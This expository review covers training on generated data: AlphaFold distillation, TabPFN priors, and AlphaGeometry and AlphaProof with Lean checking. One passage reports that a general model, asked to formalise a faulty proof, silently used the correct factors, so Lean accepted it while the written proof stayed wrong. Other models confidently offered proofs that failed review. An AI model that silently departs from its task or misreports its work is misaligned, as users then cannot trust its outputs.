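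The student can improve on its teacher even though both have the same design and the same experimental data. One reason is that the new sequences and their alignments are real data that the teacher did not train on. The other is that the student has a harder task. The teacher predicted each structure from the full alignment, while the student has to reproduce that prediction from only a sample of the related sequences and usually only a segment of the protein. Jumper and colleagues adapted this idea from "noisy student" training in image recognition.

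"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" reports that the network reaches high accuracy when trained on PDB data alone, and that self-distillation "considerably improves" it. To test individual components, the researchers removed one at a time, retrained the network, and evaluated it on 87 domains from CASP14 and 2,261 newer chains with little similarity to known structures.

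A later project gives a rough idea of how accurate a model can be without training on predicted structures. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with open training code and matched its accuracy. They trained their main model on about 132,000 unique experimental structures and about 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, ignoring predicted residues with a pLDDT below 50. They also trained versions on small random samples of the experimental structures. They left out the predictions for these versions because AlphaFold 2 had learned from the whole PDB, and its predictions would have passed on information about the withheld proteins.

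A model trained on 10,000 experimental chains passed an lDDT of 0.81 (on a 0-to-1 scale) within 7,000 training steps. The model trained on the full data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. On this measure, all the other experimental structures and the predictions together added only about 0.02. But the test proteins were an ordinary sample of new structures, so their average score is weak evidence of performance on the hardest cases. Ahdritz and colleagues also warn that models trained so briefly had not learned the less common structural elements.

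### Cross-distillation in AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 also switched to producing coordinates by diffusion, a generative method that starts from noisy atom positions and removes the noise in steps. As a result, it tended to generate compact, plausible-looking structure in disordered regions, where the real chain has no definite structure.

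Experimental data do little to correct AlphaFold 3's invented structure in disordered regions. These regions usually leave no clear signal in an experiment, so their residues are missing from the PDB entry and the model has no target for them. Abramson and colleagues filled the gaps with predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts disordered regions as long, extended ribbons, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same by training on its predictions. This method is called cross-distillation, in which the teacher model has a different design from the student. *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly*, a study that used AlphaFold 3 on a human protein complex, cites the developers' finding that the added training strongly reduced the invented structure.

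The ribbon is also inaccurate, since a disordered region moves constantly between many shapes, but it works as a label because users can recognise it as a sign that there is no fixed structure. The older model was less capable overall but handled disordered regions better, which made its predictions useful for training. According to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, the correction needed only 14,000 to 25,000 proteins, about 2 percent of the training examples by sampling weight.

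AlphaFold 3 also learned from about 41 million single-chain structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, and from its own predictions for RNA and for proteins that bind DNA. But its developers trained the confidence scores only on experimental structures. A confidence score should estimate how far a prediction is from the true structure. Scores trained against AlphaFold 2's output would instead have estimated agreement with AlphaFold 2, even where AlphaFold 2 is wrong.

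### Models of complexes in 2024 and 2025

Other developers followed with models that also predict complexes. The figures below come from the same overview. The last column gives the share of training examples that were predicted structures.

| Model | Teacher | Predicted structures | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Its own earlier version | 356,000 | 75% |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 | Over 41 million | About half |
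| Boltz-1 (2024) | AlphaFold 2 | 270,000 | 50%, then none |
| Boltz-2 (2025) | AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1 | Over 5 million | 40% |
| SeedFold (2025) | AlphaFold 2 | 26.5 million | 50% |

SeedFold offers the most direct evidence in this group that predicted structures matter. When its developers removed them partway through training and continued on experimental structures alone, accuracy within protein chains fell immediately. They attribute the drop to the switch from AlphaFold 2's structure module to diffusion networks. The structure module has the geometry of three-dimensional space built in, so rotating a protein does not change the prediction. Diffusion networks have to learn such regularities from examples, and 180,000 experimental structures are too few. However, the developers of Boltz-1 chose to drop predicted structures for the last 15,000 of 68,000 training steps. SeedFold's result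 shows that removing predicted structures can harm one system, but it does not show how a model trained without them from the start would have performed.

The variety of proteins in the training data matters as well as the number. Ahdritz and colleagues found that a model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. Most of the predicted structures used to train SeedFold are of proteins from soil, sea and gut microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Of 23 million such protein sequences, only 2 million matched existing clusters in the AlphaFold Database.

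Boltz-2 is the closest of these models to drug design, because it also predicts how strongly a small molecule (a ligand) binds to a protein. Experimental structures cover only a small fraction of possible protein–ligand pairs, so its developers added protein–ligand complexes predicted by Boltz-1, along with complexes of proteins with DNA and other partners. These predicted complexes made up 10 percent of the training examples. The developers accepted single proteins with a confidence as low as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but required at least 0.85 on a separate score for how the parts of a complex fit together. A misplaced loop far from the binding site may do little harm, whereas a ligand in the wrong place makes the example misleading. The strict threshold also means that the added complexes are mainly ones Boltz-1 already predicted with confidence, so they give Boltz-2 little help with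 unfamiliar ones.

The single-chain predictions have a related weakness. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contacts with different protein chains, such as domains that bridge parts of a large complex. They expected a future system that could predict whole complexes to remove this difficulty. AlphaFold 3 and its successors do predict whole complexes, but most of their pseudo-labels are still AlphaFold 2 predictions of single chains without their partners. The label for a bridging domain may therefore be wrong, and if the filter removes it, the student model has no predicted example of that domain.

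### Narrower tasks

Self-distillation can also extend the data for a single family of complexes. *NeoaPred* includes a model that predicts the shape of short protein fragments bound to HLA proteins, which display the fragments on cell surfaces for the immune system to inspect. The researchers trained a first version on PDB structures and used it to predict the structures of 48,930 complexes known to bind strongly. They kept the 7,860 predictions (16 percent) with a pLDDT of at least 92 and trained the final model on a mixture that included them. This high threshold keeps the errors small, but it also selects the examples that were easiest for the first version to predict.

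*Predicting Structural Susceptibility of Proteins to Proteolytic Processing* compared training with and without predicted structures for a model that estimates where enzymes are likely to cut a protein. Adding AlphaFold structures to the experimental training set improved the median accuracy. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to rebuild the experimental-only model without some of its inputs, such as the B-factor (a crystallographic measure of how much each atom's position varies), which AlphaFold structures lack. The test therefore shows a gain over a reduced version of the experimental model, but does not show how much the removed inputs would have improved accuracy.

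### Inverse folding and inherited bias

An inverse folding model takes the shape of a protein's backbone and predicts a sequence that would fold into it, which is useful for designing new proteins. In training examples built from predicted structures, the input is generated, but the label is a real, natural sequence.

Hsu and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for 12 million sequences, which enlarged their training set nearly a thousandfold. They tested the model on experimental backbones unlike those in the training data. It recovered 51 percent of the original residues overall, almost 10 percentage points more than existing methods, and 72 percent of those buried inside the protein, where surrounding atoms limit which residues fit. The existing methods also differed in design, so the gain cannot be attributed to the predicted structures alone.

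*AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) made a cleaner comparison and reported a less favourable result. It matched experimental structures with the AlphaFold Database's predictions for the same proteins, trained one set of models on each, and kept the validation and test data the same. The predicted structures agreed closely with the experimental ones, but the models trained on the predictions did markedly worse at inverse folding. Their training loss fell much as the other models' did, but their loss on unseen experimental structures was higher or fluctuated erratically.

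The most likely explanation is that predicted backbones differ from experimental ones in small, systematic ways. These differences barely affect an overall measure of agreement, but an inverse-folding model can learn to rely on them, and experimental structures lack them. The sequences, which serve as the labels, were all correct, so checking them would not have found the problem.

The two results are compatible. Hsu and colleagues added predictions to experimental structures, which covered millions more proteins. The 2025 comparison replaced experimental structures with predicted ones for the same proteins, which introduced the bias without the extra coverage. A developer who already has experimental structures therefore has good reason to keep them in the training mixture, and to test on experimental structures whatever the mixture.

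NVIDIA found a different problem with the same database when it trained Proteina-Atomistica, a model that generates new proteins with all their atoms. The database contains pairs of sequence and structure that current folding models, including AlphaFold 2 itself, cannot reproduce, and NVIDIA concluded that many of the sequences may not fold into their assigned structures. It kept a representative structure from each cluster in the database, discarded the natural sequence, and used ProteinMPNN, an inverse-folding model, to generate several new sequences for each structure. A folding model then predicted the structure of each new sequence. The resulting pairs are consistent with the folding model, which is useful because developers usually judge such generators by refolding their designs. But both the sequences and the structures now come from models, and a sequence that a folding model handles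 well may still fail to fold in the laboratory.

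## Generated problems whose answers can be checked

Developers filter predicted protein structures with confidence scores, but those scores come from trained models and can be wrong in the same places as the structures. Mathematics allows a stricter filter, because once a proof is in a formal language, a program can check each step against fixed rules without relying on anything a model has learned.

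A generator of proofs can fail most of the time if a verifier checks its output, because only accepted proofs enter the training set. A force field that labels structures, by contrast, has to be accurate almost everywhere, because the student model trained on its labels also learns its errors. If one proof attempt in 50 succeeds, each training example takes 50 attempts on average, but it is as sound as one from a generator that never fails. The student can also become better than the generator, since it learns only from the successes. However, the verifier does not determine which problems are attempted, and a problem that no attempt solves contributes no proof.

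### Theorems from random figures

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for Olympiad geometry, learned from problems that a program generated together with their proofs. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) used generated problems in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* because very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check.

The program first draws a random figure, adding one object at a time so that the premises cannot contradict one another. A symbolic engine then deduces every fact it can. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". The other handles the algebra of angles, ratios and distances. Given $a-b=b-c$ and $d-c=a-d$, for example, both $2b$ and $2d$ equal $a+c$, so it adds $b=d$. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new.

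The program next picks one deduced fact, $N$, and traces the deductions back to $P$, the smallest set of premises needed to prove $N$. The steps in between form the proof, $G(N)$. Each triple $(P, N, G(N))$ is a problem with its solution, and the solution is correct as long as the engine's rules are.

These proofs would teach a model only what the engine can already do. Hard geometry problems usually need an auxiliary point, which the problem does not mention, and the engine cannot introduce new points. Suppose a random figure contains a triangle $ABC$ with $AB=AC$, and the midpoint $D$ of $BC$. The engine deduces that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal, because triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ have equal sides. The proof uses $D$, but the statement about the two angles makes sense without it. The program therefore moves $D$ from the premises into the proof. The problem now mentions only the triangle,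 and its solution begins by constructing $D$. A model that learns to write such solutions learns to propose auxiliary points without any human examples.

Many of the points moved in this way were unnecessary, so the program tries deleting each subset of the auxiliary points, reruns the engine each time, and keeps the shortest proof that still works.

Trinh and colleagues ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems, 9 million of which had auxiliary points. Each theorem took about four processor-minutes. They trained a language model with 151 million parameters on the whole set, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million. To solve a new problem, the engine first deduces what it can. If it does not reach the goal, the model generates a point to add and the engine runs again, which wastes time if the point is bad but cannot make the proof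 wrong.

The test set was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of which appeared in the generated data.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry trained on a fifth of the data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
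| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

GPT-4, a far more general model, helped the engine solve one more problem, while the small model trained on generated theorems helped it solve 11 more. A model trained without the ordinary deductions solved four fewer problems, probably because an auxiliary point helps only if this particular engine can use it.

Later work casts doubt on how much the trained model contributed to AlphaGeometry's result. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, came within four problems of AlphaGeometry using classical symbolic methods and no trained model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, and a hand-written heuristic solved 28. These results come from a different system, and AlphaGeometry's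 engine might not do as well with random points, but they suggest that a fast engine and a large search can replace much of what the model learned. Verifiers can also have bugs. The same paper warns that programming mistakes in AlphaGeometry may have let through erroneous proofs, and an IMO gold medallist checked the new system's proofs by hand.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, written as 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, compared with 27 for the original system and about 41 for an average gold medallist. Its training set had around 300 million theorems, from figures up to twice as large as those used for the original system. Half of the theorems needed auxiliary points, up from 9 percent. The team also built an engine more than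 300 times faster, a larger language model and a better search, so the gain has several causes.

Six of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry2 did not solve could not be expressed in its formal language. They included inequalities and problems about an arbitrary number of points. The generator produces problems in the same language, so the training data also lacked these kinds of problem, and generating more random figures would not have added them.

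### A general model that supplies the questions

AlphaGeometry's method needs an engine that can deduce nearly everything of interest from a set of premises. Algebra and number theory lack such an engine, but their proofs can be checked in Lean, a formal language. A Lean user builds a proof from short commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved, and a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Lean's users have written a large library of proofs, Mathlib, but far fewer competition problems exist in Lean than in ordinary language.

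AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, uses a general language model to fill this gap. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean, starting with about 2,500 expert translations. The model then retranslated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and an early AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. The translations it could prove equivalent were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The finished translator turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

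The general model supplied these statements without proofs, and a narrow model with 3 billion parameters had to find the proofs. The narrow model first trained on code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from Mathlib's human-written proofs. Given the current state of a proof, it suggests promising tactics and estimates how many steps remain.

A search program uses both outputs to build a tree of partial proofs. From state $s$, it follows the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

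$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here $Q$ is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the tactic, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The number $\tau$ controls how sharply the search favours tactics the model rates as more probable, and $c$ sets the weight of the whole second term, which favours tactics the search has tried less often. Suppose $c$ and $\tau$ are both 1, and the search has tried one tactic eight times, with a $Q$ of 0.6 and a probability of 0.7. A second tactic is untried, with a $Q$ of 0.4 and a probability of 0.2. The scores are 0.82 and 0.97, so the search tries the second tactic next.

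The system randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove each statement. Lean checks the result, and only the steps of successful proofs and disproofs become training data. As the model improves, it solves harder statements, which provide harder training examples. Hubert and colleagues adapted this loop from AlphaZero. The system spends most of its effort on statements that it solves only some of the time. Translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days on one of Google's TPU chips, and the training loop took about 80,000.

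The system can also train for a single problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and a copy of the prover trains on those it can prove or disprove. On a set of past non-geometry IMO problems, a long search solved 43.7 percent, and training on variants raised this to 58.3 percent. The training took 500 TPU-days per problem, compared with half a TPU-day for the search.

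At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two or three days of such training. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of gold. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, and for these Gemini produced hundreds of candidate answers. Nearly all of these were wrong, but Gemini was still useful because AlphaProof could quickly refute most of the wrong answers.

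### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For instance, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, while many textbooks start at 1. The claim that $n(n+1)\ge 2$ for every natural number $n$ is true in such a textbook, but its word-for-word translation into Lean fails at $n=0$. Lean would accept a disproof of the translation even though the original claim is true.

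Mistranslations are common. Before the 2024 contest, AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 60 percent of 50 representative IMO problems into Lean, with rates ranging from 81 percent in algebra to 33 percent in combinatorics. These errors do little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can prove or disprove using valid steps. But they matter a great deal when someone wants the answer to a particular problem, so experts translated the five IMO problems by hand.

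Even when a formal statement is faithful to the original theorem, a valid formal proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem is that $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x=0$, where $p$ is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

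Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

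A model learning to write Lean can safely train on everything that Lean accepts, but a model learning to write ordinary mathematical prose cannot safely train on the text paired with those proofs, because the text may contain a bad factorisation even when the formal proof is flawless. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve this, since someone then has to check the translation.

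### Specialised provers and general models in 2026

Specialised provers have improved quickly on formal benchmarks. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 Lean problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) solved 13 percent, according to the comparison in *Goedel-Architect* (2026). Leanstral 1.5, an open model that Mistral released in July 2026, solved 587, or 87 percent. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* attributes this figure to Mistral and ranks only the closed Aleph Prover higher. In a test on 57 software repositories, Leanstral also found five previously unreported bugs.

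General models have improved faster on problems outside such benchmarks. In July 2025, a general reasoning model from OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, writing in ordinary language without Lean or any other tool, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Without a verifier, though, such models were unreliable on research problems. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians posed ten unpublished problems in the First Proof challenge. In the group's own trials, general models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

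By August, the general models were also writing formal proofs. OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten open research problems and then written a Lean proof for each. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices, and notes that the Lean proofs may not establish everything claimed. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Lean had checked many of the proofs, but outside experts had not reviewed them all.

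These results do not compare the two kinds of system on the same problems, and most of the figures come from the systems' developers. But general models produced the most striking mathematics of late 2026, so a developer can no longer assume that a narrow prover will be the strongest available. The better reasons to build one are its size, its cost and the freedom to run and modify it. The verifier is still important, because a general model's proofs need checking as much as a narrow model's.

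### Chemical reactions from templates

In chemistry, the final check takes place in a laboratory, so developers use substitute checks. Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to the starting materials that could make it. Many retrosynthesis models learn from reactions in American patents, where a few reaction types are very common and most are rare. To correct this imbalance, developers generate more reactions from templates. A template records which bonds change in a reaction and what surrounds them. The review *Predictive chemistry* describes it as a crude "rule of chemistry".

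Grandjean, Kreutter and Reymond (2026), in *Data augmentation in a triple transformer loop retrosynthesis model*, extracted 14,024 reaction templates that each had at least five examples in the patents. They applied the templates in reverse to known molecules to generate possible starting materials. One model then predicted the reagents, and a second, the forward model, predicted the product from the starting materials and reagents without having the intended product as input. They accepted a reaction only if the forward model returned the original molecule with confidence above 95 percent. Of about 60 million candidates, 38.5 million gave the right product, and 27.5 million of those also passed the confidence threshold.

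The forward model at first rejected nearly everything because it was sensitive to trivial differences far from the reacting atoms, such as an ethyl group in place of a methyl group. Marking the atoms that take part in the reaction, an adjustment a proof checker would never need, raised the acceptance rate.

Grandjean and colleagues then trained retrosynthesis systems on about 1.1 million of the accepted reactions, with no more than 100 per template, and compared them with systems trained on patent reactions. A proposal counted as correct if a forward model predicted that it would give the desired product. When every template counted equally, the score on patent reactions rose from 78.2 to 83.4 percent for systems that used marked atoms, and from 62.6 to 69.0 percent for those that did not. When every reaction counted equally, the score rose from 90.4 to 91.9 percent with marked atoms but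 fell from 82.8 to 78.6 percent without them. Balanced data helped most with rare reactions. But the grading also relied on a forward model, so part of the gain may be better agreement between models instead of better chemistry.

A template can confirm that the starting materials contain the right groups, that the bonds change in a way recorded in the patents, and that the desired product follows. The templates in this study cover only the reacting atoms and their direct neighbours, so they can't show whether the rest of the molecule would interfere. For example, if a template joins an acid to an amine and the starting material has a second amine elsewhere, the template still fits, even though the acid may attach to the wrong amine in the lab. The forward model uses whole molecules and can catch some of these cases, but it was trained on the same patents and has the least data on the rare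 reactions that the generated data are meant to supply.

Only an experiment can show whether the reaction happens, how much product it gives, what else forms, and whether the predicted catalyst and solvent work. The patents are a limited substitute. The procedure regenerated 39.9 percent of the patent reactions when the comparison ignored reagents and 13.3 percent when it included them, so some of its output is known chemistry. But 98.6 percent of the accepted reactions pair starting materials and products in ways that do not appear in the patent set, so the set has no laboratory results for them. *RSGPT* (Deng, 2025) reports a retrosynthesis model pre-trained on a far larger set of ten billion examples, too many to test in a laboratory.

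## Training on data sampled from simulators and from a prior

A prover has to search for the answer to each generated problem, but in much of statistics and physics, a program can pick an answer at random and then simulate the data it would produce. The answer might be the angle of a throw or the rule that links the columns of a table. The label is correct by construction, so the method needs no teacher or verifier.

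A prior is a probability distribution over possible explanations before anyone has seen the data. Each training step draws one explanation from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, hides part of the result and trains the network to predict the hidden part. That part may be the next observation or the quantity that drove the simulation. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) calls networks that predict observations in this way prior-data fitted networks. The trained network takes a whole real dataset as input and returns a probability for each possible answer, without further training.

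### Why log loss leads to the right probabilities

Let $t$ be a possible world, $D$ the observed data, $x$ a new input and $y$ the unknown answer for it. Bayesian statistics gives the prediction

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt$$

This is the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all possible worlds, weighting each world by its plausibility given the data. For most useful priors, nobody can calculate the integral exactly.

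The network's prediction is $q_\phi(y\mid x,D)$, where $\phi$ denotes its adjustable parameters. Training uses only individual simulated answers and minimises the log loss, which is large when the network gives the true answer a low probability:

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{D,x,y}\big[-\log q_\phi(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

Now consider all the simulations that share the same $D$ and $x$. Their hidden answers differ, because different worlds can produce the same data, and the frequencies of those answers are exactly $p(y\mid x,D)$. Averaging over $y$ first therefore gives

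$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and it does not depend on $\phi$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it.

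Suppose the possible worlds are coins whose probability of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A coin shows three heads in four tosses. The plausibility of each $\theta$ is then proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, and the probability that the next toss is heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta\cdot\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{4}{6}$$

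A network can learn this number from simulations, without a formula. Out of a million simulated coins, about 200,000 show three heads in four tosses, and about 133,000 of those land heads on the fifth. If the network outputs $q$ for this input, its average loss is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln q-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at two-thirds. An output of three-quarters, the observed frequency, would raise the loss from 0.637 to 0.654. The best output also depends on the prior. If the simulated coins all had a $\theta$ between 0.4 and 0.6, it would be 0.51 for the same four tosses.

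Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves for which the exact posterior predictive can be computed. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with more simulated datasets. When they also made the smoothness and scale of the curves uncertain, the exact formula no longer applied. In that setting, the network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations did and ran more than 200 times faster than either. *Universal priors* (2026) reports similarly close agreement with an exact Bayesian estimator in a different statistical problem.

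These networks learn to draw inferences under the prior. Their knowledge of the world comes from the people who wrote the prior and from the dataset they are given when used.

### TabPFN and its artificial tables

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network for tables. It fills in one column, such as a diagnosis, from the others. This task is narrow, though the tables can come from any science. For about 20 years, the strongest methods were decision-tree methods such as CatBoost, which need training on each new table.

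In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN entirely on artificial tables. For each table, a program randomly chooses a size and difficulty, then generates a random causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. To make a row, it feeds random noise into the nodes that have no causes and passes the values along the arrows. Each arrow applies a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a step that turns numbers into categories, and adds more noise. The program then picks some nodes as the input columns and one as the target.

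Because the table includes only some of the nodes, a column can predict the target without causing it. For example, a hidden node may drive two others, one of which becomes a column and the other the target. Real data can have the same structure, as when stained fingers predict lung disease because smoking causes both. The program also distorts scales, sorts some values into bins and leaves some cells empty, so that the network learns to handle these common defects.

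The full training set had around 100 million tables, and training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets and 28 real regression datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0.

| Task and settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
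|---|---|---|
| Classification, default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat every competing method, even when those methods were tuned for four hours. It also matched default CatBoost with half as many training rows. However, the rescaling can make small differences in accuracy look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets.

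TabPFN is slow when a user needs one prediction at a time. On a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, a single prediction took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues also expected tree-based methods to do better on larger tables and on relationships with many abrupt jumps. TabPFN's advantage may not extend to every field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* compared the two kinds of model in medicine and reached the conclusion in its title.

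### Successors up to 2026

Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, has extended it to much larger tables. These are the limits and sizes given in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), with the parameter counts of the classification models where the company trained separate ones:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 (the 2025 study) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
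| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

A model that accepts a million rows will not necessarily predict well from them. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models, including three open models of the same general kind as TabPFN, on 142 real datasets. Those three did best on small tables and on random splits, where the test rows come from the same pool as the training rows. Older methods did better on very large tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a source missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs helped to build this benchmark, so the unfavourable results did not come from a competitor.

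Prior Labs then added artificial tables with grouped data and many columns to the prior. It reported that a version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on all seven benchmarks in its results, including the one from *Beyond IID*. Tuned neural networks did better on the grouped, time-ordered and large datasets in that benchmark, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped and time-ordered data with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs also departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure for grouped data.

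Other developers have had similar success with artificial tables. Neuralk-AI trained its Seldon model only on tables generated from random causal graphs. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the model ranked fourth of 109 entries on TabArena, a public leaderboard.

Nobody has yet worked out how much of this progress is due to better priors. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that TabPFN-v2 changed both the prior and the network, so the gains cannot be credited to either alone. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well priors cover real tables. They described every table by 21 statistics, such as the share of categorical columns and the balance between classes. They generated 1,024 tables with each of several models' priors and checked which real tables had a close artificial neighbour.

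The prior of *TabICLv2* (2026), an open model, covered 57.9 percent of the 38 classification datasets on TabArena, while a reconstruction of the prior of another model, TabSwift, covered none. TabICLv2 was also the most accurate of the four models that Zhao and colleagues compared, but the link between coverage and accuracy mostly disappeared once they adjusted for each model's average coverage. The models also differ in design and training, so the comparison does not show that better coverage made TabICLv2 more accurate.

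### Recovering hidden quantities with a simulator

Scientists often have a simulator that generates data from physical parameters, but no usable formula for the probability of the data given the parameters. Simulation-based inference trains a network to infer the parameters from the data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a simulated ball thrown at an unknown angle. The ball is always thrown with the same force, but the tailwind and the measurement error vary.

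They draw 1,000 angles from a prior, simulate a distance for each and train a network to predict the angle from the distance. The loss is the same as before, with the parameter $\theta$ in place of the next observation:

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\big]$$

The same derivation applies here, so the best possible output is the posterior $p(\theta\mid x)$, the probability of each angle given the distance. For a throw of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both travel that far. A network that returned a single best estimate might give an angle between the peaks, which would be wrong whether the throw was low or high.

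An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameters at random and keeps those whose simulated data fall close to the observation. A strict definition of "close" discards nearly every simulation, while a loose one makes the estimate less precise, and the search has to be repeated for each new observation. A trained network can estimate the parameters immediately, whether the observation is 15 or 16 metres. This speed is useful for events that astronomers have to analyse as they happen, such as the mergers in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2025).

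### Testing the stated uncertainties

Simulation makes it easy to check a network's uncertainty estimates because the true parameters are known. Researchers simulate many new datasets, and for each dataset they use the network to compute a region that should contain the true value with 90 percent probability. The fraction of regions that contain it is called the expected coverage. If only 780 of 1,000 regions contain the true value, the network is overconfident.

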